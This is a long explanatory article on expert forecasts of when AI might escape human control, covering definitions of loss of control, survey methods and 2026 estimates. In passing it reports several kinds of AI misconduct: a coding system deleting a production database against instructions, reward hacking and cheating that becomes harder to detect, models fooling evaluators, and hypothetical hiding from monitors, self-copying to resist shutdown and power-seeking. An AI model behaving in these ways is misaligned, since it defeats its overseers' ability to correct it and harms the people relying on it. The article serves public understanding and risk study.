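# How soon AI could turn against its makers

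## What it means for AI to turn against its makers, and how a date is put on it

In technical terms, AI "turning against" its makers usually means loss of control, also called AI takeover. This is a hypothetical event in which AI systems pursue goals their makers did not intend and people can no longer stop or correct them. The idea is about as old as the computer. Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers, and that "at some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control". Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned in 1960 against giving a purpose to a machine that acts too fast for anyone to interrupt it. Critch and Krueger (2020) quote both passages in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, and neither passage gives a year for the event.

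Many estimates range from 10 to 100 years away, and some that experts gave in 2026 are shorter. Much of this variation comes from people answering different questions. Some estimate when machines could do every job, which is a different event from a takeover, and others give a probability with no date.

### What counts as loss of control

Experts have not settled on a definition. Under the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, one or more AI systems must operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires only that people lose the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

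*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) uses a real case to show how far apart these two definitions are. A coding system deleted an entire production database despite explicit instructions to change nothing. This was arguably loss of control under the EU wording, since nobody was reliably directing the system, but not under the other wording, since people easily regained control. The term can be even broader. In *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect such events from public information, even a chatbot that gets around one of its guardrails technically qualifies.

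By that standard the date lies in the past. The forecasts people argue about concern the top of the scale, which Stix and colleagues split into three degrees:

- Deviation does damage below about $1.4 billion, a US government threshold for a national-level event, adjusted for inflation.
- Bounded loss of control does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
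- Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as an event can be, human extinction being the standard example.

A single broken rule is the mildest form of an AI turning against its makers, if it counts at all. *SysAdmin* (2026), a study of power-seeking in AI models, also distinguishes one unsanctioned act in a controlled test from a situation in which people cannot correct a system or shut it down.

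Human misuse of AI is different from AI turning against its makers. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sorts AI risks by who or what bears the main responsibility. If someone uses an AI system to design a virus or attack a power grid, the system may work exactly as its designers planned, and the fault lies with the user. In misalignment, the system pursues something other than what people intended, even though they meant well. Misuse could also lead to loss of control if someone deliberately instructed an AI system to escape human control, out of malice or a belief that AI ought to be free. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes this among the possible routes to loss of control.

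Accidents are harder to exclude from the definition. A driverless car that misreads a junction and crashes has failed, but nothing in it works to keep the harm going once somebody cuts the power. Stix and colleagues call a fault with no wrong goal behind it a "pure malfunction". But they think such a fault could still set off a real loss of control if people had already given AI systems enough access and authority.

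People could also lose control slowly, without any AI resisting them. They hand over more and more decisions, the decisions become too complex to check, and human oversight becomes a formality. Researchers call this passive loss of control. Active loss of control, where a system works around or against oversight, is closer to what most people mean by AI turning on its makers.

### Three things that must coincide

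The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three factors that would allow an active loss of control: an AI's ability to resist people, goals that give it a reason to, and an opportunity.

To turn against its makers, an AI system would have to hide what it was doing from the people and programs that monitor it, carry out long plans unaided, and keep running while someone tried to switch it off, perhaps by copying itself to other computers. Experts don't agree on what mix of these skills would be enough.

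An AI system has a goal, in the sense used here, if it keeps steering towards some result. It need not be conscious or bear a grudge. Training can instil the wrong goal without anyone noticing. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. In another, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at giving correct answers.

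A wrong goal is harmless in a coin game, but the case that one could lead to takeover rests on an argument called instrumental convergence, which Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) summarise in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. The argument is that a system pursuing almost any objective strongly enough will tend to gather resources, preserve itself and resist interference, because those things help with nearly every objective. Its weak point is the assumption that future systems will behave like single-minded agents. Critch and Krueger take the danger seriously but prefer not to rely on that assumption.

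People decide how much opportunity an AI system has to turn against its makers, because they control its access to critical equipment, its channels to the outside world, and what it may do without asking. An agent with access to cloud computing has opportunities that a customer-service chatbot lacks.

All three conditions have to hold at once, so the danger can't arrive before the last of them does. A forecast of what machines will be able to do covers only the ability, so it can't date the danger by itself. The opportunity depends on what companies and governments choose to connect AI to. The goals depend on progress in alignment, the problem of getting a system to pursue what its makers intend. Uuk and colleagues note that sufficient safety measures could keep even an unaligned system under control.

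Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 experimental studies of eight properties relevant to loss of control, including deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication, and rated how well each study measured its target. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible" overall, which is a grade for the evidence and does not mean the probability is low. None of the 19 studies scored high on whether its results would carry over to real use. Studies of the most dangerous properties may never do so, because researchers can't responsibly run realistic tests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly concludes that the evidence concerns component capabilities and does not show that current systems could cause a full loss of control.

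The review by Uuk and colleagues covers systems only up to mid-2025, which is a long time ago in this field. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, found that AI agents could not yet work alone for long enough, but this also describes an earlier generation. Both are baselines that help judge whether the necessary capabilities exist, and neither gives a year when AI could turn against its makers.

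### Why a date for human-level AI is not a date for danger

Most of the dates in circulation belong to one of three milestones of ability.

Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) define HLMI as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They told respondents to think about feasibility and ignore adoption. AI Impacts asks separately about the full automation of labour, the point at which machines could carry out every occupation.

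Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled people across most intellectual work. Surveys define it differently, and their definitions often leave out physical work.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence in 1998 as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills.

None of these dates marks when AI becomes dangerous, which could happen earlier or later. Danger may come later, or never, because a machine that could do every job may have harmless goals or no opportunity to act on harmful ones. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a small poll by the publication Cybernews, in which 22.3% of 103 AI researchers answered in October 2026 that AGI already exists. Those researchers evidently don't think that AGI and takeover are the same event. There may also be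 a long gap between AI matching people and far surpassing them. The median respondent to Grace and colleagues gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans two years after HLMI, and 60% after thirty years.

Critch and Krueger argue that AI could threaten humanity's survival without first reaching human level, generality or superintelligence. They compare such an AI to a virus, which can kill a large animal without being smarter, because it only has to overcome the animal's immune system. An AI system that copied itself faster than people could respond, or that was extremely good at manipulating governments, might be unstoppable even if it were poor at many ordinary jobs.

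They therefore date three thresholds separately: when AI transforms the world on the scale of the industrial revolution, when people can no longer stop that transformation, and when they can no longer survive it. The thresholds could be reached at the same time or decades apart. HLMI doesn't match any of them exactly, but it is a rough proxy for when AI gains the ability, and it is useful mainly because researchers have asked about it repeatedly in almost the same words.

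### The three forms of an estimate

A forecaster can express the timing of an event in three ways. A median date is the year by which the event has a 50% chance of having happened. A probability by a fixed year is the forecaster's estimate of the chance that the event will have happened by a year the questioner picks. A conditional date is the year in which the forecaster expects the event if it happens at all.

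A median date and a probability by a fixed year both come from the same curve, which shows the chance of an event rising over time. Grace and colleagues asked half their respondents for the years by which the chance of a milestone would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. They asked the other half for the chance by fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. They then fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that the fitting and the averaging both involve judgement calls, so the median date depends partly on the analyst's choices.

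Forecasts of catastrophe usually give the probability that it will happen by a fixed year. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, a panel of 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause catastrophic harm by 2030, while an earlier forecasting tournament put the probability of human extinction from AI this century near 3%. Most of those forecasters probably don't expect the catastrophe, so it makes little sense to ask them when they expect it.

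Suppose Maria thinks there is a 10% chance of an AI takeover this century, and that if none happens by 2100, the danger will have passed for good.

| By the end of | Maria's chance of takeover | Her chance, assuming takeover happens |
|---|---|---|
| 2035 | 2% | 20% |
| 2050 | 5% | 50% |
| 2075 | 8% | 80% |
| 2100 | 10% | 100% |

Maria's own curve stops at 10% and never reaches 50%, so she has no median date for takeover. The right-hand column divides each chance by the total of 10%, and it passes 50% in 2050, which is her conditional date. A headline reading "expert expects AI takeover by 2050" would be badly wrong, because she thinks there is a 90% chance that takeover never happens. Someone who put the total at 60%, with the same timing, would have the same conditional date but would also have a true median date, a little before 2080.

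The HLMI dates depend on a different sort of condition. Grace and colleagues told respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", so the dates don't account for a war or collapse severe enough to halt research. The question about full automation did not include this instruction.

### Where the range of 10 to 100 years comes from

The most distant dates depend a lot on how surveys word their questions. One version of the AI Impacts question asks for the chance of extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, "within the next 100 years". A respondent who answers 5% is giving the chance over the whole century, not a prediction for its last year. Some forecasts do give dates that far away, but for automation. In the latest AI Impacts survey, which Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) covers, the median date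 for machines being able to do every occupation was 2098, compared with 2042 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).

A familiar kind of warning gives the probability of disaster within ten years. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize and helped to found modern AI, called a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate". That estimate implies a 90% chance that it won't happen in that time.

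Some warnings from 2026 give an even shorter timeframe. In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". His statement doesn't include a percentage or a year.

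## When AI researchers expect machines to match people

The most widely quoted dates for when machines will match people come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which AI Impacts has run four times. In the latest round, the median date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 2042. AI Impacts calculates this median from answers that mostly name other years or give only probabilities. The result depends a good deal on the method of calculation, and even more on how the question is worded.

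### From one researcher's answers to a single date

For its surveys of experts, AI Impacts writes to everyone it can reach who published in a given year at one of five leading conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) or in a leading journal, the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. For the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues found email addresses for 20,066 authors and received responses from 2,778, or 15% of those whose addresses worked. They offered every respondent $50 because a pilot had shown that payment brought in more replies.

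To keep the survey short, AI Impacts asks a random subset of respondents most of the questions. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the question about HLMI and 774 answered the one about full automation of labour. The version of the HLMI question that asks for probabilities instead of years used dates 10, 20 and 40 years ahead. The other timing questions used 50 years instead of 40. This mismatch began as a mistake in an earlier survey, and AI Impacts kept it so the rounds would stay comparable.

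Suppose that in October 2023 Elena answers the version of the HLMI question that asks for years. She gives a 10% chance of HLMI within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50, which are the median answers Adamczewski lists for that version. Her answers make three points on a graph, at 2028, 2043 and 2073.

AI Impacts needs her probability for every year, so it draws a curve through or near the three points. It uses the gamma distribution, in which the chance that HLMI has arrived *t* years from now is

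F(t) = 1 / (Γ(k) θ^k) × ∫₀ᵗ x^(k−1) e^(−x/θ) dx

*k* sets the shape of the curve, and θ stretches it over more or fewer years. The factor in front of the integral only makes the probabilities add up to 100%. A program looks for the *k* and θ that minimize the squared differences between the curve and Elena's three probabilities. With *k* at 1.5 and θ at 17 years, the curve gives 10%, 50% and 88% at her three dates, which is close to what she said.

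David is more sceptical. He answers 20, 50 and 100 years, which are the 85th-percentile answers in 2023, so only about 15% of respondents gave later years. A curve with *k* at 3 and θ at 18.7 years fits him well. To combine the two, AI Impacts would average their probabilities year by year:

| Years after the survey | Elena's curve | David's curve | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 9% | 30% |
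| 30 | 68% | 22% | 45% |
| 34 | 74% | 27% | 51% |
| 50 | 88% | 50% | 69% |

The average passes 50% after about 33.5 years, so this two-person survey's median date is around 2057. The procedure is the same with 1,714 people.

AI Impacts averages people's probabilities rather than their years, so someone who answers "never" adds a curve that stays near zero. Averaging the years would be simpler, but a single "never", which AI Impacts records as 100 million years, would make the mean useless. In Adamczewski's table, a few such answers raise the mean for a 90% chance of HLMI to about 457,000 years.

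One of Adamczewski's two objections to this method is that a gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it generally can't pass through three points. Some of the fits are bad. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve put it at 99.98%. But when he replaced the gamma curves with ones that matched every answer exactly, the combined result barely changed.

Adamczewski's other objection, to the averaging, matters more. The average of 1% and 10% is 5.5%. If the first person is ten times more doubtful and says 0.1%, the average is still 5.05%, so a very confident sceptic lowers it hardly more than a mild one. A standard alternative, the geometric mean of the odds, would give 3.2% and 1.0% in those two cases, but it doesn't work when people answer 0% or 100%, as many did. Adamczewski instead takes the median of the individual curves, and says he has very low confidence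 that this is an improvement.

### Asking for years or asking for probabilities

The two versions of the question produce very different answers. AI Impacts asked some respondents for the year by which HLMI would have a 50% chance of arriving, and the typical answer was 20 years away. It asked others how likely HLMI was within a given number of years, and the typical answer was 30% for 20 years and 50% for 40 years.

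After the fitting and averaging, Grace and colleagues got a median date of 2040 (17 years from 2023) for one half of the sample and 2057 (34 years) for the other. The published date of 2047 gives the halves equal weight. Grace and colleagues don't know which version is more accurate, and there is no obvious way to find out before the event.

So the date moves by 17 years depending on which of two reasonable ways the question is asked. Comparing survey rounds is safer, since AI Impacts uses both versions each time. In 2022 the combined forecast was 37 years away, and even the later of the two 2023 results was closer than that.

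### How the date has moved

| Year the researchers answered | Median date for HLMI | Median date for full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | more than 60 years after HLMI |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

Some accounts give 2059 for the 2022 round, which was the figure AI Impacts first published before it made small corrections to its code.

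The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) hardly changed for six years, then moved 13 years earlier in the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. ChatGPT and GPT-4 launched during that period. AI Impacts also widened its invitations from two venues to six, which could have brought in people with different views. But Grace and colleagues checked the respondents from the original two venues separately and found that those respondents' opinions were very similar to everyone else's.

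The other forecasts in the 2023 survey moved much less. Grace and colleagues asked about 32 specific tasks in both years, and the forecast dates for these moved only one year earlier on average. For 11 of the tasks, the date moved later. If researchers had worked out the HLMI date by adding up the remaining steps, their dates for those steps would probably have moved more. Many of them seem to have changed their general impression of the field instead, which may still have been the right thing to do.

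AI Impacts published the latest results in 2026 in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio, it sent 19,874 invitations to people who had published in 2023 and received 2,052 replies (10%). It kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The respondents answered in December 2024, so the results were more than 18 months old when they appeared and don't reflect anything AI companies released in 2025 or 2026. The same people would probably give an earlier date now if the trend has continued.

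An older survey complicates this trend. In 2012 and 2013, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom polled about 170 people, many from conferences on AGI and the theory of AI. The typical respondent gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by around 2040 to 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075. The 50% date is close to the newest one from AI Impacts and well before the one from 2016.

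Müller and Bostrom and AI Impacts defined "high-level machine intelligence" differently, so their surveys don't show that experts became more pessimistic in between and then changed their minds again. Müller and Bostrom meant a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. AI Impacts set a harder milestone, a machine that could do every task better and more cheaply than people. People who attend conferences on AGI may also expect it sooner than AI researchers in general.

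The two definitions are easy to mix up. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, describes the AI Impacts results using the definition that is easier to meet. A reader would think that researchers in 2023 expected machines to do most jobs at a typical person's level by 2047, but they gave that date for a much harder milestone.

An easier milestone probably also explains part of the gap between AI Impacts and the Cybernews poll of October 2026. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't trained for. Playtech reports that 22.3% thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 19.4% expected it in three to five years. Together, that is about two thirds of respondents. Yet 52.4% thought AGI would take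 a fundamental breakthrough, so some of them must expect the breakthrough soon. With only 103 respondents, the poll is much weaker evidence than a survey of 1,580, but it is almost two years more recent.

### Why full automation comes so much later

The second column of dates in the table is harder to explain than the first. Jobs are made up of tasks, so if HLMI means that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it should also bring full automation of jobs, or very nearly.

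In the 2022 survey, researchers expected full automation 104 years after high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The gap was 69 years in the 2023 survey and 56 years in the latest one. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the gap can't come from asking different kinds of people. Grace and colleagues say they don't know the reason, but they offer several possibilities.

Only the HLMI question includes the assumption that science will not suffer a major disruption, so respondents who expect a war or an economic collapse might give a later date for full automation. This could explain some of the difference, but respondents would have to be extremely pessimistic about the rest of the century for it to add 69 years.

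The two questions also have different lead-ups. Before asking about full automation, AI Impacts asks respondents when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then asks them to think of a job likely to be among the last automated. This makes them concentrate on the hardest cases. Someone who reads "every task" without those earlier questions may picture ordinary office work and forget the exceptions. This explanation is plausible, and AI Impacts could test it by asking the same questions before the HLMI one.

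Respondents' answers don't really support another possible explanation, that the word "occupations" makes people think of physical work, where machines have further to go. When naming jobs likely to be among the last automated, they most often named jobs in computing and mathematics (91 answers), followed by the sciences (77) and healthcare (56). If robots' clumsiness had been their main concern, more of them would probably have named trades such as building and plumbing.

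Respondents may also have estimated when machines would actually take over the jobs, despite being told to consider only what is feasible. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, similarly suggests that people may expect humans to bar AI from at least one job somewhere. If full automation must cover every occupation, one protected profession could postpone it indefinitely. AI Impacts tells respondents to leave out anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, but some may have had such jobs in mind anyway.

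Which date deserves more trust depends on which explanation is right. If thinking through particular jobs causes the gap, the later date is arguably the more careful answer, and the popular HLMI date comes from people who hadn't thought about the hard cases. If respondents ended up predicting laws and hiring decisions, the earlier date is the better measure of what machines could do. It would also be more relevant to loss of control, because an AI system can be dangerous whether or not it is allowed to practise medicine.

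Another problem with the median date for full automation, 2116, is that it comes from averaging two groups of forecasts that disagree almost completely. Adamczewski plotted how likely each respondent in 2023 thought full automation was by 2080 and by 2100, and found two large clusters, one near zero and one near certainty. The averaged curve doesn't reach 80% until 2843, because respondents who think full automation will never happen, or not for many centuries, lower the average.

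Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found that only one gave both the 2047 date for high-level machine intelligence and the 2116 date for full automation. Six gave only the 2047 date, and the other 13 gave neither. A writer can accurately quote the survey's 2047 date to suggest that human-level AI is near, or its 2116 date to suggest that it is far off.

His solution is to treat the two questions as different wordings of one question and weight them equally, which gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He recommends quoting only the first and last dates, so that readers see a range. The range is useful, but merging the questions is questionable. If half the sample were really predicting adoption, the merged figure would mix forecasts of two different events, and 2073 would not be a forecast for either.

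In the 2023 survey, researchers gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2027 and a 10% chance of full automation by 2037. These dates probably matter more than the median dates for deciding when safety measures need to be ready, since a 10% chance of being unprepared is a lot.

### How much individual researchers disagree

Even people who answered the same version of the HLMI question disagreed widely. Adamczewski reports that in 2023, the middle 70% of answers for when HLMI would have an even chance of arriving ranged from 7 to 50 years away, or from 2030 to 2073. When AI Impacts instead asked for the chance of HLMI within 20 years, the middle 70% of answers ranged from 4% to 75%.

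On his merged question, a quarter of respondents gave less than a 1% chance of full automation by 2048, and a quarter gave more than 60%. Part of this spread comes from the wording, since his merged figures combine every version of the questions, but people who read the same wording also disagreed.

Graphs of the survey can hide how much the respondents disagree. AI Impacts usually draws a narrow band around its average curve, which shows how precisely the survey measured the average. With thousands of respondents, the average is precise even if hardly any of them agree with it. Adamczewski notes that a band wide enough to hold 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the whole graph.

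The researchers may not realise how much their forecasts differ. When Grace and colleagues asked them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would arrive, 44% said not much and only 10% said a lot. Those with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others did.

### Who answers, and who doesn't

The usual complaint about the survey is its low response rate. In 2023, 85% of the people AI Impacts contacted didn't reply, and in the latest round about 90% didn't. If those who replied hold unusual views, a large sample won't correct for that. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, answers this and other criticisms in AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

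She replies that a 15% response rate is normal for a survey of this size. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median rate of 26%, but rates dropped as the invitation list grew, to around 10% for lists of more than 20,000 people. A comparable survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues got 4%. This shows that AI Impacts did its job competently, though a normal response rate can still produce a biased sample.

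Grace thinks people worried about AI are probably more likely to take part in the survey, but that there are too few of them to affect the results. The invitation describes the subject only as the future of AI progress and doesn't mention risk. Of the people who answered at least one question in 2023, 95% reached the last page, so hardly anyone quit because of the content. Only 10.3% said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, so the share who work on AI safety is roughly that at most.

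She also compared groups that responded at different rates. Women took part at about 66% of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, but they made up only about a tenth of the people invited. Researchers who had studied in Asia took part at 84% of the average rate and expected HLMI earlier than others did, so a balanced sample would have given a slightly earlier date.

These are good answers to most of the critics, who charged that alarmists had inflated the survey's estimates of extinction risk. They do less to support the survey's dates. Grace's strongest check is that people who had barely thought about the subject gave the same median risk as everyone else, and she offers no equivalent check for timing.

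AI Impacts' surveys would have a selection bias even if every researcher responded, because people who think AI has a great future are more likely to become AI researchers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists this sort of selection among the weaknesses of expert surveys.

The survey probably misses some of the people who expect the fastest progress. The leading AI companies have been publishing less at the six venues, and Portfolio reports that AI Impacts thinks their researchers are underrepresented as a result. The heads of those companies expect much faster progress than the typical expert does. If their staff agree with them, including more of them would make the survey's predicted date earlier. Company staff also see new systems first, although they have a financial interest in the technology's success.

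Grace concedes that researchers contradict themselves when the wording of a question changes, and that their predicted dates vary so widely that most must be fairly inaccurate. But she argues that governments and companies already act on guesses about the future of AI, usually without admitting it, and that the guesses of a few thousand informed people are better than those of whoever happens to be deciding. She would treat the results as rough estimates and as a reason to study the question properly.

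## When experts expect AI to escape human control

AI Impacts asks researchers how likely an AI catastrophe is, but not which year they expect it in. The dates in the news come from individuals. Their 2026 estimates range from a few months to about ten years away, and most are based on judgement rather than calculation.

### How likely AI researchers think a catastrophe is

AI Impacts asks respondents for the probability of human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The question has three versions, which differ in the cause and the deadline, and each respondent sees only one.

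| What the question asks about | 2023 median | 2023 mean | Latest median | Latest mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any AI advances, no deadline | 5% | 16.2% | 10% | 18.3% |
| Human inability to control AI, no deadline | 10% | 19.4% | – | – |
| Any AI advances, within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% | – | – |
| All three combined | – | – | – | 18.2% |

The 2023 figures come from Grace and colleagues. Researchers gave the latest figures in December 2024. Those come from Portfolio, which reports separate results only for the first question.

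The median for that question doubled, but the mean rose by only about two percentage points, so researchers probably became somewhat more worried, but not twice as worried. People usually answer such questions in round numbers like 5% or 10%, so the median can double when a small share of them switch from 5% to 10%. In the latest survey, 51% of the answers to the three questions combined were 10% or higher.

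The survey question closest to this topic asked about extinction caused by losing control of AI. In 2023, the median probability people gave for this was twice the median for extinction caused by AI in any way. Those estimates are inconsistent, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. Different people answered each question, so no individual contradicted themselves, but the 2022 survey found the same pattern. Naming a specific cause probably raised the estimates by making the disaster easier to imagine.

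Wording can have far larger effects than this. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates estimated the existential risk from AI. Those who first saw example odds for other unlikely events gave estimates nearly six orders of magnitude lower than those who didn't. AI researchers are more used to probabilities, so they may be less easily swayed.

None of these answers can be turned into a date, because two of the questions have no deadline and the third covers a whole century. One respondent might think all the risk falls in the five years after high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), while another spreads it evenly over the century, and both would answer 5%. If the risk were the same every year, it would take about 1,350 years to reach 50%, which is unlikely to be what any respondent had in mind.

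AI Impacts came closer to asking for a date in 2023, when it surveyed researchers about what the leading AI systems would be like in 2043. Of the eleven traits it listed, "take actions to attain power" was the only one the median respondent thought less likely than not. But 82% thought it likely or very likely that some systems would find unexpected ways to achieve their goals.

### Paul Christiano's three years

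The most prominent near-term estimate comes from Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training method behind modern chatbots and joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026. He opened a lecture in Toronto on 9 November by saying there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (transcript in Christiano and Wiblin, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, 2026). By takeover he means that even the US president would be as powerless to stop the AI systems as one person facing the US military.

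He said that much of the risk lies towards the end of the three years or later, but that there is "meaningful risk even in the next six to 12 months". He also said that he has no quantitative model and no similar past events to count, so any number is "an expression of someone's subjective opinion".

He thinks the chance of a takeover would be roughly 50% if people built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He expects the real chance to be lower because development won't go that fast, but still "exceptionally high" with realistic government policies. The 50% estimate has no deadline, so it doesn't mean a 50% chance of takeover within three years.

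His earlier figures were more precise. In September, he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). These figures imply that the yearly risk rises from 4% in the first year to roughly 6% in each of the next two.

The September figures may already be out of date. Infobae reports that two months before his lectures, Christiano had put the chance of a sustained acceleration in AI progress at 50%, and that he had since raised it to about two thirds. 24tv.ua's *Член совета директоров OpenAI заявляет, что уже через год мы можем оказаться* also gives a figure of about 20% for a disaster within a year, but this deserves less trust because it is second-hand, taken from the website Futurism.

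He also thinks that, if nobody slows down, there is a one in three chance that AI powerful enough to overthrow a government will exist within a year, according to Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026). This estimate is about what AI could do, not how likely it is to take over.

### Why he thinks it could be so soon

Christiano's argument about timing depends on AI taking over AI research. He says AI made more progress in mathematics in October 2026 than the field had made in the previous decade. In BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he asks what would happen if AI sped up machine learning in the same way. He grants that machine learning is messier than mathematics and depends more on scarce computing power, but companies are investing far more in automating it.

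He also cites a benchmark of freelance jobs that take people about ten hours, created by the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Infobae reports that AI systems did fewer than 2% of these jobs acceptably a year earlier and now do about 40%.

This evidence is much stronger on AI's ability to escape human control than on the chance of a takeover. In BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*, Christiano says there is a real chance that within six to 18 months people will face AI systems that would be very hard to defeat "if they wanted to escape human control". This forecast doesn't cover how likely they are to want to.

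Christiano argues that training could lead AI systems to try to escape human control. Developers reward systems for high scores, which teaches some of them to cheat. When developers penalise the cheating, the systems sometimes learn to cheat in ways that are harder to detect. Christiano fears that a capable enough system would come to treat the people supervising it as another obstacle to a high score, though he does not claim that this has happened.

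Outsiders can't check some of the most relevant evidence. Christiano said that three researchers from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, spent weeks at Anthropic studying private data and reached a conclusion similar to his about AI speeding up research, but could not publish the results. Others have reason to take his view seriously, since he may know more than they do, but they have to rely on his account of the evidence.

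### Hinton, Kokotajlo and people inside the labs

Geoffrey Hinton, who introduced the lectures, said on 11 November that he had been scaring people by telling them AI might become smarter than humans within ten years. He then heard Christiano say that "this stuff might happen in the next 18 months", and called that terrifying. Freedom Bunker's *That's Terrifying* (2026) reports the remark and includes a post with video of it.

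Hinton's ten-year figure was for when AI might outsmart people. His better-known figure of 10% to 20% is his estimate of the chance that AI escapes human control and wipes out humanity. In his reaction, he was repeating Christiano's view, so it shouldn't be counted as a second forecast of 18 months. He also thinks the danger is avoidable. Infobae reports that he told the audience there was still time to act if companies and governments stopped denying the threat.

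Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, has estimated that self-improving AI is zero to four years away. That estimate is about when AI will gain an ability, and it implies danger only when combined with another of his claims. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that he told The Verge superintelligence would have almost godlike power and probably nobody would control it. His uncertainty is wider than the zero-to-four-year range suggests, since in January 2026 he put the chance of superintelligence at 10% by 2027 and 90% by 2195.

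Some people at the AI companies are also very worried. Klainerman (2026) notes in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* that Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at more than 10%. The nonprofit Palisade Research interviewed current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. SMARTmania reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind estimated the chance of extinction at 10% or more, while Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put it at about half. SMARTmania gives no time frame for either estimate.

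Palisade Research admits that these interviews aren't representative. It approached people through its own contacts, those with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview, and safety teams are overrepresented. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind said viewers should be suspicious of her too, because an AI company pays her.

### Two small surveys from 2026

A February 2026 survey of AI safety leaders gives a better idea of typical estimates in that community. The organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for such leaders, asked attendees for their estimates, and 59 agreed to share their answers publicly.

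The median respondent gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2033 and a 25% chance by 2030. For this survey, AGI meant AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, including physical ones. The median respondent gave a 25% chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100.

The second question didn't mention AI, so the 25% also covers nuclear war, pandemics and anything else. At least one respondent attributed most of the extinction risk to the wider effects of technology, such as a nuclear war after civilisation collapses. AI is probably the largest part of the risk for most of these respondents, but the survey can't show how large. Readers are still likely to often take the 25% as the chance of an AI takeover.

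People who expected AGI sooner tended to estimate a higher risk from it, but the correlation was weak (−0.25).

The main problem with the survey is its selection of participants. People who think AI is harmless rarely become leaders in AI safety, and nobody in the sample put the risk below 5%. One critic guessed that the people invited represented only about 30% of the views in the field.

*Views on AI Existential Risk* offers a useful comparison, since it put almost the same question as AI Impacts to a different group.

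*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard University event on the subject. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40% to 60% range, compared with 5% among AI researchers in 2023. The surveys were worded slightly differently and were more than two years apart, but most of the gap probably comes from who chooses to attend such an event.

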